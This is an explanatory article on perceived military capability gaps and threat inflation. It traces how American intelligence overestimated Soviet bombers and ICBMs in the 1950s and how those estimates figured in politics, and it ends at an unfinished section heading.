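# Perceived capability gaps and threat inflation in military technology competition

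## What are a perceived capability gap and threat inflation?

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the public heard of a "bomber gap". According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet force never exceeded 150 bombers, plus about 50 aircraft used as tankers. From late 1957, the agencies expected a large Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. This "missile gap" remained an issue in American politics until 1961, when the Soviet Union turned out to have four ICBMs.

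A capability gap is a difference in military strength between two states, now or at a stated future date. A perceived gap is the difference that decision-makers believe exists. It can be accurate, too large, too small or reversed, with the stronger state believed to be the weaker one. The perceived missile gap was reversed. Greg Thielmann, a former diplomat, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of alarm.

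Threat inflation, a separate idea, means presenting a danger to others as greater than the available evidence warrants. This includes exaggerating a real danger, but not making an honest estimate that later proves wrong.

### What an estimate can get wrong

An estimate of a rival's forces can be wrong about how many weapons it has, how fast it is adding them, and what it intends to build. These errors can differ greatly in size. Suppose a rival has 20 bombers and adds two a month, but analysts believe it has 30 and adds five a month. Their estimate is too high by 10 bombers today, and their projection for three years from now is too high by 118, of which 108 come from the error in the production rate. This calculation also assumes that the rival intends to keep building bombers.

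American agencies stated that last assumption openly in a March 1956 estimate of Soviet ability to attack the United States, which is reprinted in the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Their evidence was incomplete and in places fragmentary, so they based their forecast for 1959 partly on what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft while their missiles matured, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies also listed developments that could upset the forecast, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles, which the Soviet leadership had made by the late 1950s.

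In this literature, "intentions" also refers to whether the rival means to attack, which a correct count of its missiles does not establish. Garthoff describes capabilities and intentions as separate lines of work in the early Cold War, and says nearly all the collection and analysis went into capabilities.

The CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, an account from the early 1960s, divides the contents of an estimate into facts that analysts have, facts that the rival hides, and future developments that nobody can know. According to this account, agencies almost never disagreed about the first two and nearly always disagreed about the third. The missile estimates fit this scheme badly, because Air Force intelligence gave much higher figures than the Army and Navy for Soviet missiles already in place as well as for those to come. This suggests that when evidence is thin enough,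 a count of present forces also becomes a kind of forecast.

### Honest error and threat inflation

The usual definition of threat inflation comes from *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, which Thrall and Cramer (2009) edited after the Iraq war. They call it an attempt by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify", and add that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that the word "attempt" implies intent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also uses intent to distinguish leaders who misjudge a threat and pass on their misjudgement from leaders who inflate it beyond what they themselves believe in order to persuade.

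Purpose is hard to prove, and the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a test that relies less on it and more on the claims themselves. He counts a claim as inflation, rather than what he calls ordinary conservatism, if it goes beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible. He also counts a run of worst-case assertions on largely unrelated questions, because honest analysis would be unlikely to reach an alarming answer every time. His other two signs are a double standard that favours worst-case evidence and circular argument. His example of circular argument is the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, in which officials used Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had forbidden weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

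This is more useful to historians than searching for motives, because internal papers eventually show what experts at the time thought plausible. It still leaves some cases unsettled. Thrall and Cramer describe how realists, who explain state behaviour by the need for security in a world without a higher authority, see most alleged inflation as a disagreement about how seriously to take the worst case. Hindsight can show that an estimate was wrong, but it seldom shows that the estimate was unreasonable on the evidence of the time. Psychologists also describe "motivated bias", by which people sincerely come to believe what suits them. An air force general who wants more bombers and honestly believes the enemy has a great many is therefore hard to classify.

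Iraq shows how long this dispute can last even when the records are good. Kaufmann argues that the exaggerations came from senior officials choosing assessments for their political usefulness, not from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) gives more weight to error, noting that analysts in the United States and abroad widely believed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, that some senior Iraqi officers believed it had such weapons, and that the agencies failed to flag how weak their evidence was. Both accounts can be partly right. The agencies were wrong about the weapons, but they also judged that Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked, and the administration presented that threat as greater than they had.

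In the case of the missile gap, the Air Force benefited as an institution from high estimates of Soviet missiles, and Democratic candidates gained votes by quoting them, but Thielmann thinks it is difficult to reach firm conclusions about the motives of either. That seems right, because although the benefits are a reason for suspicion, both groups would have gained the same benefits if they had sincerely believed the estimates.

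### How agencies make an estimate, and what others do with it

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgement of the American intelligence agencies on a question. They produced the first in 1950. According to the CIA's account from the early 1960s, the work began with the terms of reference, a set of questions about the country concerned. Each agency answered the questions in its own field, so the armed services' intelligence branches supplied most of the military material. A CIA office then wrote a draft, and representatives of all the agencies went through it word by word, sometimes in twenty or more day-long meetings. The heads of the agencies had the final say, and any who still disagreed recorded their objections in footnotes. The offices have changed since then, but the Congressional Research Service described much the same process in 2011.

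The procedure pushes estimators to give a figure even when the evidence does not support one. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* includes a passage in which the estimators wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet ICBMs. They could have waited for better evidence if the weapon had been less important, but they felt they had to give numbers for this one.

An NIE covers only foreign forces, so it does not by itself contain a "gap". Someone else, such as defence officials, a congressional committee or a newspaper, has to compare those forces with American ones. They usually compare future forces, because weapons take years to build and this year's budget decides what a country will have several years from now. The obvious figures to use for that future date are the existing programme for the home side and the forecast for the rival.

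The missile gap rested on this kind of comparison. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes it as the difference between American ICBM strength "as then programmed" and reasonable but wrong estimates of future Soviet strength. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* gave the United States three operational ICBMs in early 1960 and the Soviet Union perhaps ten, too few on either side to matter. The magazine expected the gap to come later, with about 72 American missiles, including those on two submarines, against about 100 Soviet ones in mid-1961, and 200–250 against 400–500 in mid-1963.

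Thielmann calls this a comparison of apples and oranges. The American number was a budgeted plan. For most of the period, the Soviet number was an estimate of what Soviet industry could produce if its leaders chose to. The Defense Department introduced an estimate of what they probably would do only in January 1960. A plan tends to look small next to an estimate of what is possible. The home government can also change its plan once it sees the forecast, so the projected gap holds only if nobody reacts to it. The gap also depends on which weapons are counted. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates accepted that the Soviet Union might have two or three times as many ICBMs as the United States in 1963, but denied that this would weaken deterrence, because the United States had 400 B-52 bombers and was adding 300 more.

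### The security dilemma and the spiral model

The effect of acting on a perceived gap depends partly on how the rival interprets the action. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) made famous the idea that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. A missile that a government builds to deter an attack can also carry one out, and a neighbouring state cannot see which purpose it is meant for. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this can lead even states with compatible aims into competition and war.

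The security dilemma does not require anyone to be mistaken. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera stresses that a state may know its weapons will alarm the other side and still see no other way to be safe. He reserves the term "spiral model", which also comes from Jervis, for conflicts fueled by misperception. Glaser links the two more closely, treating the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral, but Van Evera's distinction is more useful when the subject is false beliefs.

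In the spiral model, one side applies pressure, expecting the other to become more accommodating. The other instead becomes frightened or angry and pushes back, and the first side concludes that it was too mild. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* give a psychological explanation: people underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. Any hostile response then looks like unprovoked malice.

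A false gap fits this process closely. Suppose state A believes it is behind and builds to catch up, when it is actually ahead. State B knows its own forces, so it sees the stronger side pulling further away, and A's talk of catching up sounds like a pretext. Acemoglu (2023) separates the elements of such a case in a formal model: uncertainty about a rival's aims or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what the rival itself believes. B's mistake is of the last kind, because it does not realize that A's fear is real.

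The opposing view, which Jervis also set out, is the deterrence model. In this model the fatal mistake is to make concessions, because an aggressor takes them for weakness and demands more. Which model applies depends largely on whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it, and counts of weapons help least with that question. American estimators of the 1950s mostly assumed the answer. Garthoff writes that they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive and almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones. On their assumptions, an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to arm more than it needed to. If Soviet leaders were reacting to American weapons, the extra weapons could increase the danger they were meant to guard against.

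### Racing for numbers and racing to be first

States can compete to have more of a weapon that already works or to be first with one that does not yet exist. Time's early 1959 article *What About the Missile Gap?* distinguished between the two. The United States had trailed in ballistic missile technology in the early 1950s and had nearly closed that gap. It was still going to fall behind in numbers, partly because the Eisenhower administration had chosen to. Solid-fuel missiles were about to make the first liquid-fuel models obsolete, so Defense Secretary Neil McElroy declined to match the Soviet Union "missile for missile". Garthoff relates that Soviet leaders also held back from deploying their bulky first ICBM in quantity and waited for a better one. American forecasters had not expected this restraint.

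A false belief does different damage in each race. In a race for numbers, the state buys weapons it does not need and, through the security dilemma, may frighten its rival into buying more. The waste and tension are serious, but engineers have already tested the design, and building 500 weapons instead of 200 gives them no particular reason to skip a check. In a race to be first, time is scarce, and testing takes time. A government that believes its rival is six months from success has a reason to field a system before anyone understands how it fails, even if the rival is actually ten years away or has no programme at all.

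Errors about a new technology may also be harder to correct. A large missile force needs launch sites, and satellites photographed the Soviet ones in 1961. Evidence of progress in development is more ambiguous. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958–59, analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy concluded that the missile had problems, while Air Force analysts concluded that the problems were over and deployment had begun.

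## How did the bomber gap arise and end?

Until the mid-1950s, the Soviet long-range air force flew medium bombers, which could reach the United States only on one-way missions. A new four-engined jet, which Western analysts called the Bison, appeared at Moscow's May Day parade in 1954, and the turboprop Bear followed in July 1955. Analysts classed both as heavy bombers, able to attack another continent, and thought the Bison nearly matched the American B-52.

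American intelligence had expected the Soviets to build jet heavy bombers, but not so soon. According to the CIA history of these estimates, analysts assumed that Soviet designers would follow the American order of development, from a copy of the B-29 to something like the huge B-36 and then a jet like the B-52, with mass production by the end of the decade. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

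### From ten aircraft to forty

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the same ten Bison bombers appear to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations. They were probably the only Bisons then in existence. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts made the usual allowance for aircraft under repair or otherwise unavailable, and estimated that the Soviets had up to 40.

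Accounts of the display differ. The CIA history dates it to Aviation Day, in July, on one page and to May Day on the next. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) that ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times in July, so observers counted 60. Another common version gives the number as 28 Bisons. The figure of 40 fits the documents of the time best. In March 1956 the agencies jointly estimated, in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), that operational units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of that year.

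The figure of 40 Bisons for the start of 1956 was too high. The agencies later obtained evidence they called unusually good about the one factory known to make Bisons. It had built 65 by mid-1957, according to the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), and Army intelligence put its output at two or three a month. Counting back at that rate gives between 11 and 29 Bisons at the start of 1956. There were certainly 22 by 26 April, when competent observers saw that many in the air together with 12 Bears. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) treats that sighting as one that could not have been faked. The trick at the air display can therefore explain an error of perhaps 10 to 30 aircraft, but the forecasts were wrong by several hundred.

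### From forty aircraft to 800

The March 1956 estimate, NIE 11-56, forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Ten months later, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (SNIE 11-6-57, 1957) forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The head of Army intelligence disputed the Bison forecast in a footnote to the second estimate. He wrote that Soviet factories would have to deliver more than ten Bisons a month to get from 40 to 500 in under four years. They had been delivering two or three a month for some time. He wanted the forecast given as a range from 180, which existing production would supply, to 500.

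The other agencies did not dispute the low output. They wrote that the Soviet Union would have to assign more factories to heavy bombers, and they expected it to do so. They cited growth in the number of long-range bomber regiments (from 48 to 61 during 1956), the replacement of old piston-engined aircraft, work on refuelling in flight, and the intention they inferred from the development of the Bison and Bear. None of this pointed clearly to a large heavy bomber fleet. Between January and October 1956, the estimated number of Badgers, the newest medium bomber, rose from 310 to 585, while the estimates for Bisons and Bears did not change.

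The rest of the case was the argument from Soviet needs that the agencies had already used in March 1956. The reasoning was sound if the Soviet Union wanted a force like the American Strategic Air Command as soon as possible, but the agencies gave too little weight to the possibility that Soviet leaders would accept a small bomber force until their missiles were ready.

In a study of deception finished in May 1957, the CIA examined whether Soviet hoaxes had distorted American estimates. The agency thought this unlikely for the estimate of current bomber numbers, partly because Moscow had passed up easy ways to inflate the count. It noted that direct evidence from Soviet sources was too slight to have much influence on the forecast for 1960 either way, and added that self-deception "cannot be ruled out".

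The agencies overestimated heavy bombers but underestimated medium ones. In January 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have 700 Badgers in mid-1960, but by November they believed it had already had about 850 in mid-1957. The CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57* (1958) acknowledged both mistakes. A general tendency to exaggerate Soviet strength would have raised both estimates. The errors look more like a misjudgment of what kind of air force the Soviet Union was building, since medium bombers were suited to targets in Europe and Asia.

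### Senator Symington and the Air Force

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been Secretary of the Air Force under President Truman, was warning about Soviet airpower before the July 1955 display. That June, he said that the Soviet Union led in two of the five main categories of airpower and probably in two more, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He opened hearings on airpower in April 1956. His subcommittee heard 100 witnesses in 63 sessions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings*.

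The best-known witness was General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command. He testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on and might therefore feel that it should attack. He also said that Russia would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s, according to a report in Papers Past from the month or so of debate that followed. Senate Democrats proposed an extra $1.16 billion for the Air Force. Republicans offered $500 million, most of it for B-52s. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought neither sum was necessary, "or I would have asked for it".

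Wilson and the generals were partly counting different things. *Bombers and Aircraft Carriers*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a statement from that May in which Wilson defined American airpower to include the aircraft of every service, the reserves, the civil air fleet and the aircraft industry. According to *Twining Due for New Questioning*, a press report from the hearings, nobody disputed the American lead in quality at the time, and the argument was over how to stay ahead by 1958 to 1960.

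According to Arms Control Wonk, the majority report found that the Soviet Union already had more bombers in the B-52's class than the United States, and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force received more money. The two Republicans on the subcommittee disagreed. One of them, Leverett Saltonstall, called the majority unduly pessimistic in *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report*.

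The Air Force's warnings about 1958 and after are hard to condemn as threat inflation, which Kaufmann defines as claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. The warnings were broadly in line with the secret forecast of 700 heavy bombers, which civilian agencies had also approved. The Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons is more suspect, since that was more than double the agencies' joint estimate.

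### What the U-2 photographs changed

The U-2 was a CIA spy plane that flew above 69,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It made five flights over the Soviet Union between 4 and 10 July 1956. According to the CIA's history of the programme (1992), the first two searched for Bison bombers. One passed over Leningrad and several major military airfields. The other photographed the factory near Moscow that built them and the airfield where crews tested them. Photo interpreters studied the film until the end of August and found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases the film covered.

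The dates and figures do not support accounts that blame the U-2 for the overestimate. According to these accounts, a flight on 9 July photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bomber bases, which sharply raised the forecasts. But the agencies had already forecast 700 heavy bombers in March, four months before the first flight over Soviet territory. Multiplying 30 Bisons by the number of bases would also have implied that hundreds were already in service, yet the agencies' figure for 1 October was 40, the same as for January. The forecast did rise from 700 to 800, but the new figure was for a date a year later. The route is also doubtful because, according to the CIA history, the 9 July flights covered Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia, and the Leningrad flight took place on 4 July.

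The photographs ended the bomber gap as far as the White House was concerned, and it cited them in turning down Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography.

The agencies were still predicting 800 heavy bombers six months after the flights, partly because the photographs could not settle the matter alone. The nine bases photographed were about a third of the roughly 27 that the agencies believed Soviet long-range bombers used, and at least 22 Bisons had been flying in April, so they had to be somewhere else. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* makes a similar point, that empty bases did not in themselves mean the factories were idle. President Eisenhower also halted the overflights on 10 July, after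 a Soviet protest, and for months refused to let the aircraft back over the Soviet interior.

Secrecy slowed the correction further. The CIA's security office considered U-2 information too sensitive for the agency's own publications, and many analysts who worked on estimates never saw it. When the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress who did not know the U-2 existed suggested that either someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force, or the White House had ordered the new ones cut to save money. The White House, the CIA and the Air Force could not produce the U-2 photographs to answer these suspicions.

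### How the forecasts came down

By the spring of 1957, the Soviet bomber force was well short of the forecast. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by the middle of the year. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, a memorandum of 16 May 1957, put the actual numbers at 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears, and conceded that this called the figure of 800 into question. It judged that the agencies could probably agree on a lower current count immediately, but favored waiting for the next annual estimate. Estimating the future force required several more months of evidence, and the memorandum opposed revising one part of the military forecast in isolation.

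That annual estimate, NIE 11-4-57, appeared in November and cut the forecast for mid-1960 to 400–600 aircraft, now including tankers. Its text came close to the truth in suggesting that Soviet planners had probably chosen a modest programme because they thought general war unlikely, a large fleet was very expensive, medium bombers could fly one-way missions in an emergency, and better weapons were a few years off. But its figures still required the force to grow at least fourfold in three years. Army and Joint Staff intelligence objected that they saw no sign of the rise in production that even the lower figures assumed. Air Force intelligence thought the numbers were too low, and wanted to count all 400–600 aircraft as bombers and add 300–350 tankers.

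In 1958 the intelligence agencies dropped their forecast of a large Soviet bomber fleet. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, compared the new estimate with the old one for the White House. The agencies now forecast only 100–200 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960, and judged that Moscow had probably decided within the previous year or so against a rapid buildup with its existing models.

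| Estimate | Date | Forecast for | Bisons | Bears | All heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 | 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 | – | – |
| NIE 11-56 | March 1956 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| SNIE 11-6-57 | January 1957 | mid-1960 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| NIE 11-4-57 | November 1957 | mid-1960 | – | – | 400–600, with tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 | 1958 | mid-1960 | – | – | 100–200, with tankers |
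| Actual | | | fewer than 100 ever built | about 100 in service | at most 150, plus about 50 tankers |

The actual figures in the last row count different things. "Fewer than 100", from the CIA history, includes every Bison the Soviet Union built, even those it later converted into tankers. The figure of about 100 Bears includes those in the long-range air force but not those built for the navy. The last column gives Garthoff's maximum, which is larger because it covers the whole heavy bomber force. On any of these counts, the 1954 forecast for the Bison, which analysts made before the air display, was the closest.

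Soviet leaders were apparently never satisfied with the Bison. Air Force intelligence was slower than the other agencies to abandon the idea of a large Bison fleet. In May 1958 it suggested that Bisons might be coming from factories that no U-2 had yet photographed, but a flight over one of them in December 1959 found no sign of the bomber. By then the agencies had begun to worry about missiles. In the same 1958 estimate that cut the bomber forecast, they had projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1962.

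## How did the missile gap arise and end?

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real. American analysts followed the missile tests with radar, intercepted signals and two U-2 flights over or near the launch site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. They soon had a fair idea of what the missile could do, but almost no evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making or where it planned to deploy them.

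The SS-6 missile worked better as a space rocket than as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, ran on supercooled propellant that could not stay in its tanks for long, and depended on railways and large fixed installations. The Soviet Union deployed it on only four launchers, all at one complex, according to a 1963 estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published.

### Where the figure of 500 came from

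Before the test, the agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961. They then moved that date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to a CIA briefing text, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. Their special estimate of December 1957, SNIE 11-10-57, stated that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten (CIA, 1957). Counting from the new date, those estimates put the 100 between mid-1959 and mid-1960, and the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

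According to a footnote to the same estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, the agencies "arbitrarily defined" a substantial capability as 500 ICBMs with trained units at completed launching sites. The figure was therefore a threshold for missiles ready for use rather than a count. The agencies then worked out how soon the Soviet Union could reach that level if its leaders wanted to.

A joint estimate in December 1957 forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs and then 500, and its earliest dates put the total at 500 by mid-1960. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, presents the two numbers as separate forecasts for 1960, 100 from the CIA and 500 from the Air Force. The split between a cautious CIA and an alarmist Air Force came in later years. In a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, the journalist Fred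 Kaplan found no dispute between the two over the forecast of 500 in late 1957.

Kaplan also thinks the number came from American targeting studies, which had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy its presumed targets. When the bombers failed to appear, he writes, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. This is hard to prove, but it is consistent with the timing and with the word "arbitrarily" in the estimate. Analysts who had assumed that Moscow wanted a large force for attacking the United States could explain the missing bombers by a switch to missiles, without reconsidering that assumption.

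### The Gaither Report and Khrushchev's bluff

Eisenhower had asked a committee for a second opinion on early warning of a Soviet attack and on protecting civilians. Its secret study, the Gaither Report, was ready on 7 November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and was soon being discussed publicly. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the record of a public forum, Kaplan says the committee foresaw that by about 1961 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on their bases in a surprise attack, leaving too few to strike back.

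This argument made the forecasts matter in a way that comparing totals did not. The bombers sat on a limited number of unprotected airfields, and Kaplan writes that 100 missiles could have demolished almost all of them. Halving a forecast of 500 therefore did little to calm anyone who accepted the argument. The danger would pass only when the United States had missiles that could survive an attack, on Polaris submarines and in the hardened shelters planned for the new Minuteman.

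Khrushchev tried to sustain the alarm. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, relates that on 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. On another occasion he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said that the actual number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

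Timothy Naftali, a historian who has worked on Soviet records, told the JFK Library forum that Khrushchev was bluffing out of weakness. Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were short of money. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and rely on strategic missiles that would take years to develop, accepting that the Soviet Union would stay behind for the time being. He needed to hide this weakness because he thought the United States would exploit it.

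The bluff influenced analysts as well as newspapers. Parkinson and Potter record that a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted as fact that mass production of missiles had begun. In 1957 the agency had concluded that Soviet hoaxes probably had not distorted its count of bombers. For missiles, however, it relied on a production claim from the man with the most to gain by exaggerating, and it had very little other evidence.

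### Six tests

By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs, although it had tested about a dozen shorter-range missiles. Thomas Lanphier, a former aide to Senator Symington, pointed out that this fitted the forecasts badly. He worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, and in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it could be considered reliable. After only six flights, the Soviet Union was not going to have 100 missiles in service within a year or two.

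Lanphier decided there must have been many more tests and that someone was hiding them from Allen Dulles, the CIA director. Symington took him to see Dulles in August. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel looked into the claim, found nothing to support it, and suggested that Lanphier's sources in Air Force intelligence had been counting tests of shorter-range missiles. At the end of the month, Symington told Eisenhower that the intelligence was wrong. Eisenhower had already had an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Kaplan thinks the answer gave Eisenhower the confidence to resist claims of a missile gap.

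Lanphier was right that the tests and the forecast were incompatible, but he drew the wrong conclusion from this. The forecast was mistaken, and the CIA did not begin to act on the error until the following year. In the meantime, Defense Secretary McElroy told Congress in early 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

In August 1959 Dulles convened a panel of missile experts from industry and the armed services. They had expected the Soviet Union to have made 30 to 40 ICBM tests by then, but it had made 25. They now concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, not as a crash effort. They estimated that it would produce no more than 400 to 500 missiles, possibly by late 1962, which left their earlier upper limit of 500 unchanged.

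### From "could" to "probably would"

The next estimate of Soviet missile strength, NIE 11-8-59, appeared in February 1960. In the text printed as the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies agreed that the Soviet programme was "not a crash program" and forecast 140–200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. Earlier forecasts had counted missiles, but this one put the number on launchers first because a missile without a launcher cannot take part in an opening attack. By Kaplan's account, the same estimate allowed for a considerably larger number of missiles, 175–270, in mid-1961.

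In January, Defense Secretary Gates had told House committees about another change in the estimates. He said earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability", while the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union probably would build. On that basis, he saw no missile gap.

This was the better question for planning a budget, because a government that always buys enough to match a rival's maximum will nearly always buy too much. But the new method was introduced in an election year and lowered an embarrassing number, so Democrats suspected that the administration had changed the measure to suit its spending. Lyndon Johnson began a closed Senate hearing on 29 January by saying that the members wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied several times that the figures reflected new evidence as well as a new yardstick. He said the Soviet Union then had "a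 few, say ten" operational ICBMs.

At the JFK Library, the historian John Prados told a long-lived story about this hearing. In it, Symington asked Dulles to divide 36 by 12, and the next day's *New York Times* reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a Soviet lead of three to one. Prados added that Dulles had refused to discuss the new estimate. But in the secret transcript that Parkinson and Potter cite, Dulles takes the senators through his forecasts with charts, so at least that part needs correcting.

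Thielmann's article also gives the number 36, as the CIA's forecast for the end of 1960, with 100 to follow by mid-1961. The estimate itself was higher, with 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140–200 a year later. Thielmann says the Soviet Union actually had two deployed missiles at the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter give four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The figures may differ because one is for missiles and the other is for launchers.

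The new method had not brought the agencies close to the truth on either count, and Parkinson and Potter's account of the arithmetic suggests why. The February range ran from the output of one missile factory to the output of two, so the "probable" figures still rested on what Soviet factories could make. The agencies had not learned that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few SS-6s, and they saw the missile's continuing tests as strong evidence that wide deployment would follow.

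### Looking for launch sites

After the Senate hearing, Dulles ordered a new search through all the evidence. An interagency group examined about 95 suspected ICBM launch sites. By September 1960 it could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four as possible and none as probable.

Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's leading missile analysts, used American experience to estimate what a Soviet programme of 500 missiles would require. He arrived at numerous factories and as many as 500,000 construction workers. There was no sign of activity on that scale, which should have counted heavily against the forecasts. But analysts could always answer that U-2s had not yet photographed much of the Soviet Union. The CIA's 1968 review of the episode says that the estimators would not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that there had been no deployment.

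The U-2 that the Soviet Union shot down on 1 May 1960 was meant to settle part of the argument. Its targets included the SS-6 complex at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and Yur'ya, where a site for a newer missile was under construction. The flights over the Soviet Union then stopped, and the estimates grew further apart. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the agencies' August 1960 estimates of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961: 50 for the Army and Navy, 150 for the CIA and 200 for the Air Force. For mid-1963 the estimates ranged from 200 to 700. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960, the agencies admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of the Soviet ICBM production rate.

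### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for president. In the 1960 debates he said the Soviet Union had made a breakthrough and would outnumber the United States in missiles "by '61-2-3". Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy had some access to the secret figures, though his defenders sometimes say he had none. Dulles briefed him for over two hours on 23 July 1960, and afterwards wrote to Eisenhower that he had covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers.

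Dulles did not necessarily tell Kennedy that there was no gap. According to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history of these briefings, Dulles kept very close to the national estimates when he answered questions about Soviet missiles. The estimate in force on 23 July dated from February and projected 140–200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961. *Time* had expected the United States to have about 72 missiles by then. An accurate summary of that estimate would have led any listener to believe in a gap.

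Kennedy asked Dulles how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles said that this was a question for the Defense Department. The White House refused until the end of August to let Gates brief Kennedy. Dulles's second briefing, on 19 September, lasted about half an hour. His list of the subjects discussed includes the Soviet space programme but not missiles.

Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers, although he had other information. He sat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which received CIA briefings, and he had heard administration officials deny the gap in open and closed hearings. Under Kaufmann's test, a claim inflates a threat if it goes beyond what experts at the time found plausible. Kennedy's claim did not go that far, since the agencies' agreed forecast also implied a Soviet lead in 1961, but his choice of the highest available figures is harder to defend.

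By the time of the second briefing, a satellite had returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union, but Dulles did not tell Kennedy. When Kennedy asked what would replace the U-2, Dulles answered only in general terms. In a memorandum since released by the CIA, Dulles told the White House that he would say no more on the subject unless instructed to. Telling Kennedy more would have made little difference before the election, because the satellite did not produce useful photographs in quantity until December.

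In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded as president, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the "myth" of the missile gap on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread it.

### A satellite, an explosion and a spy

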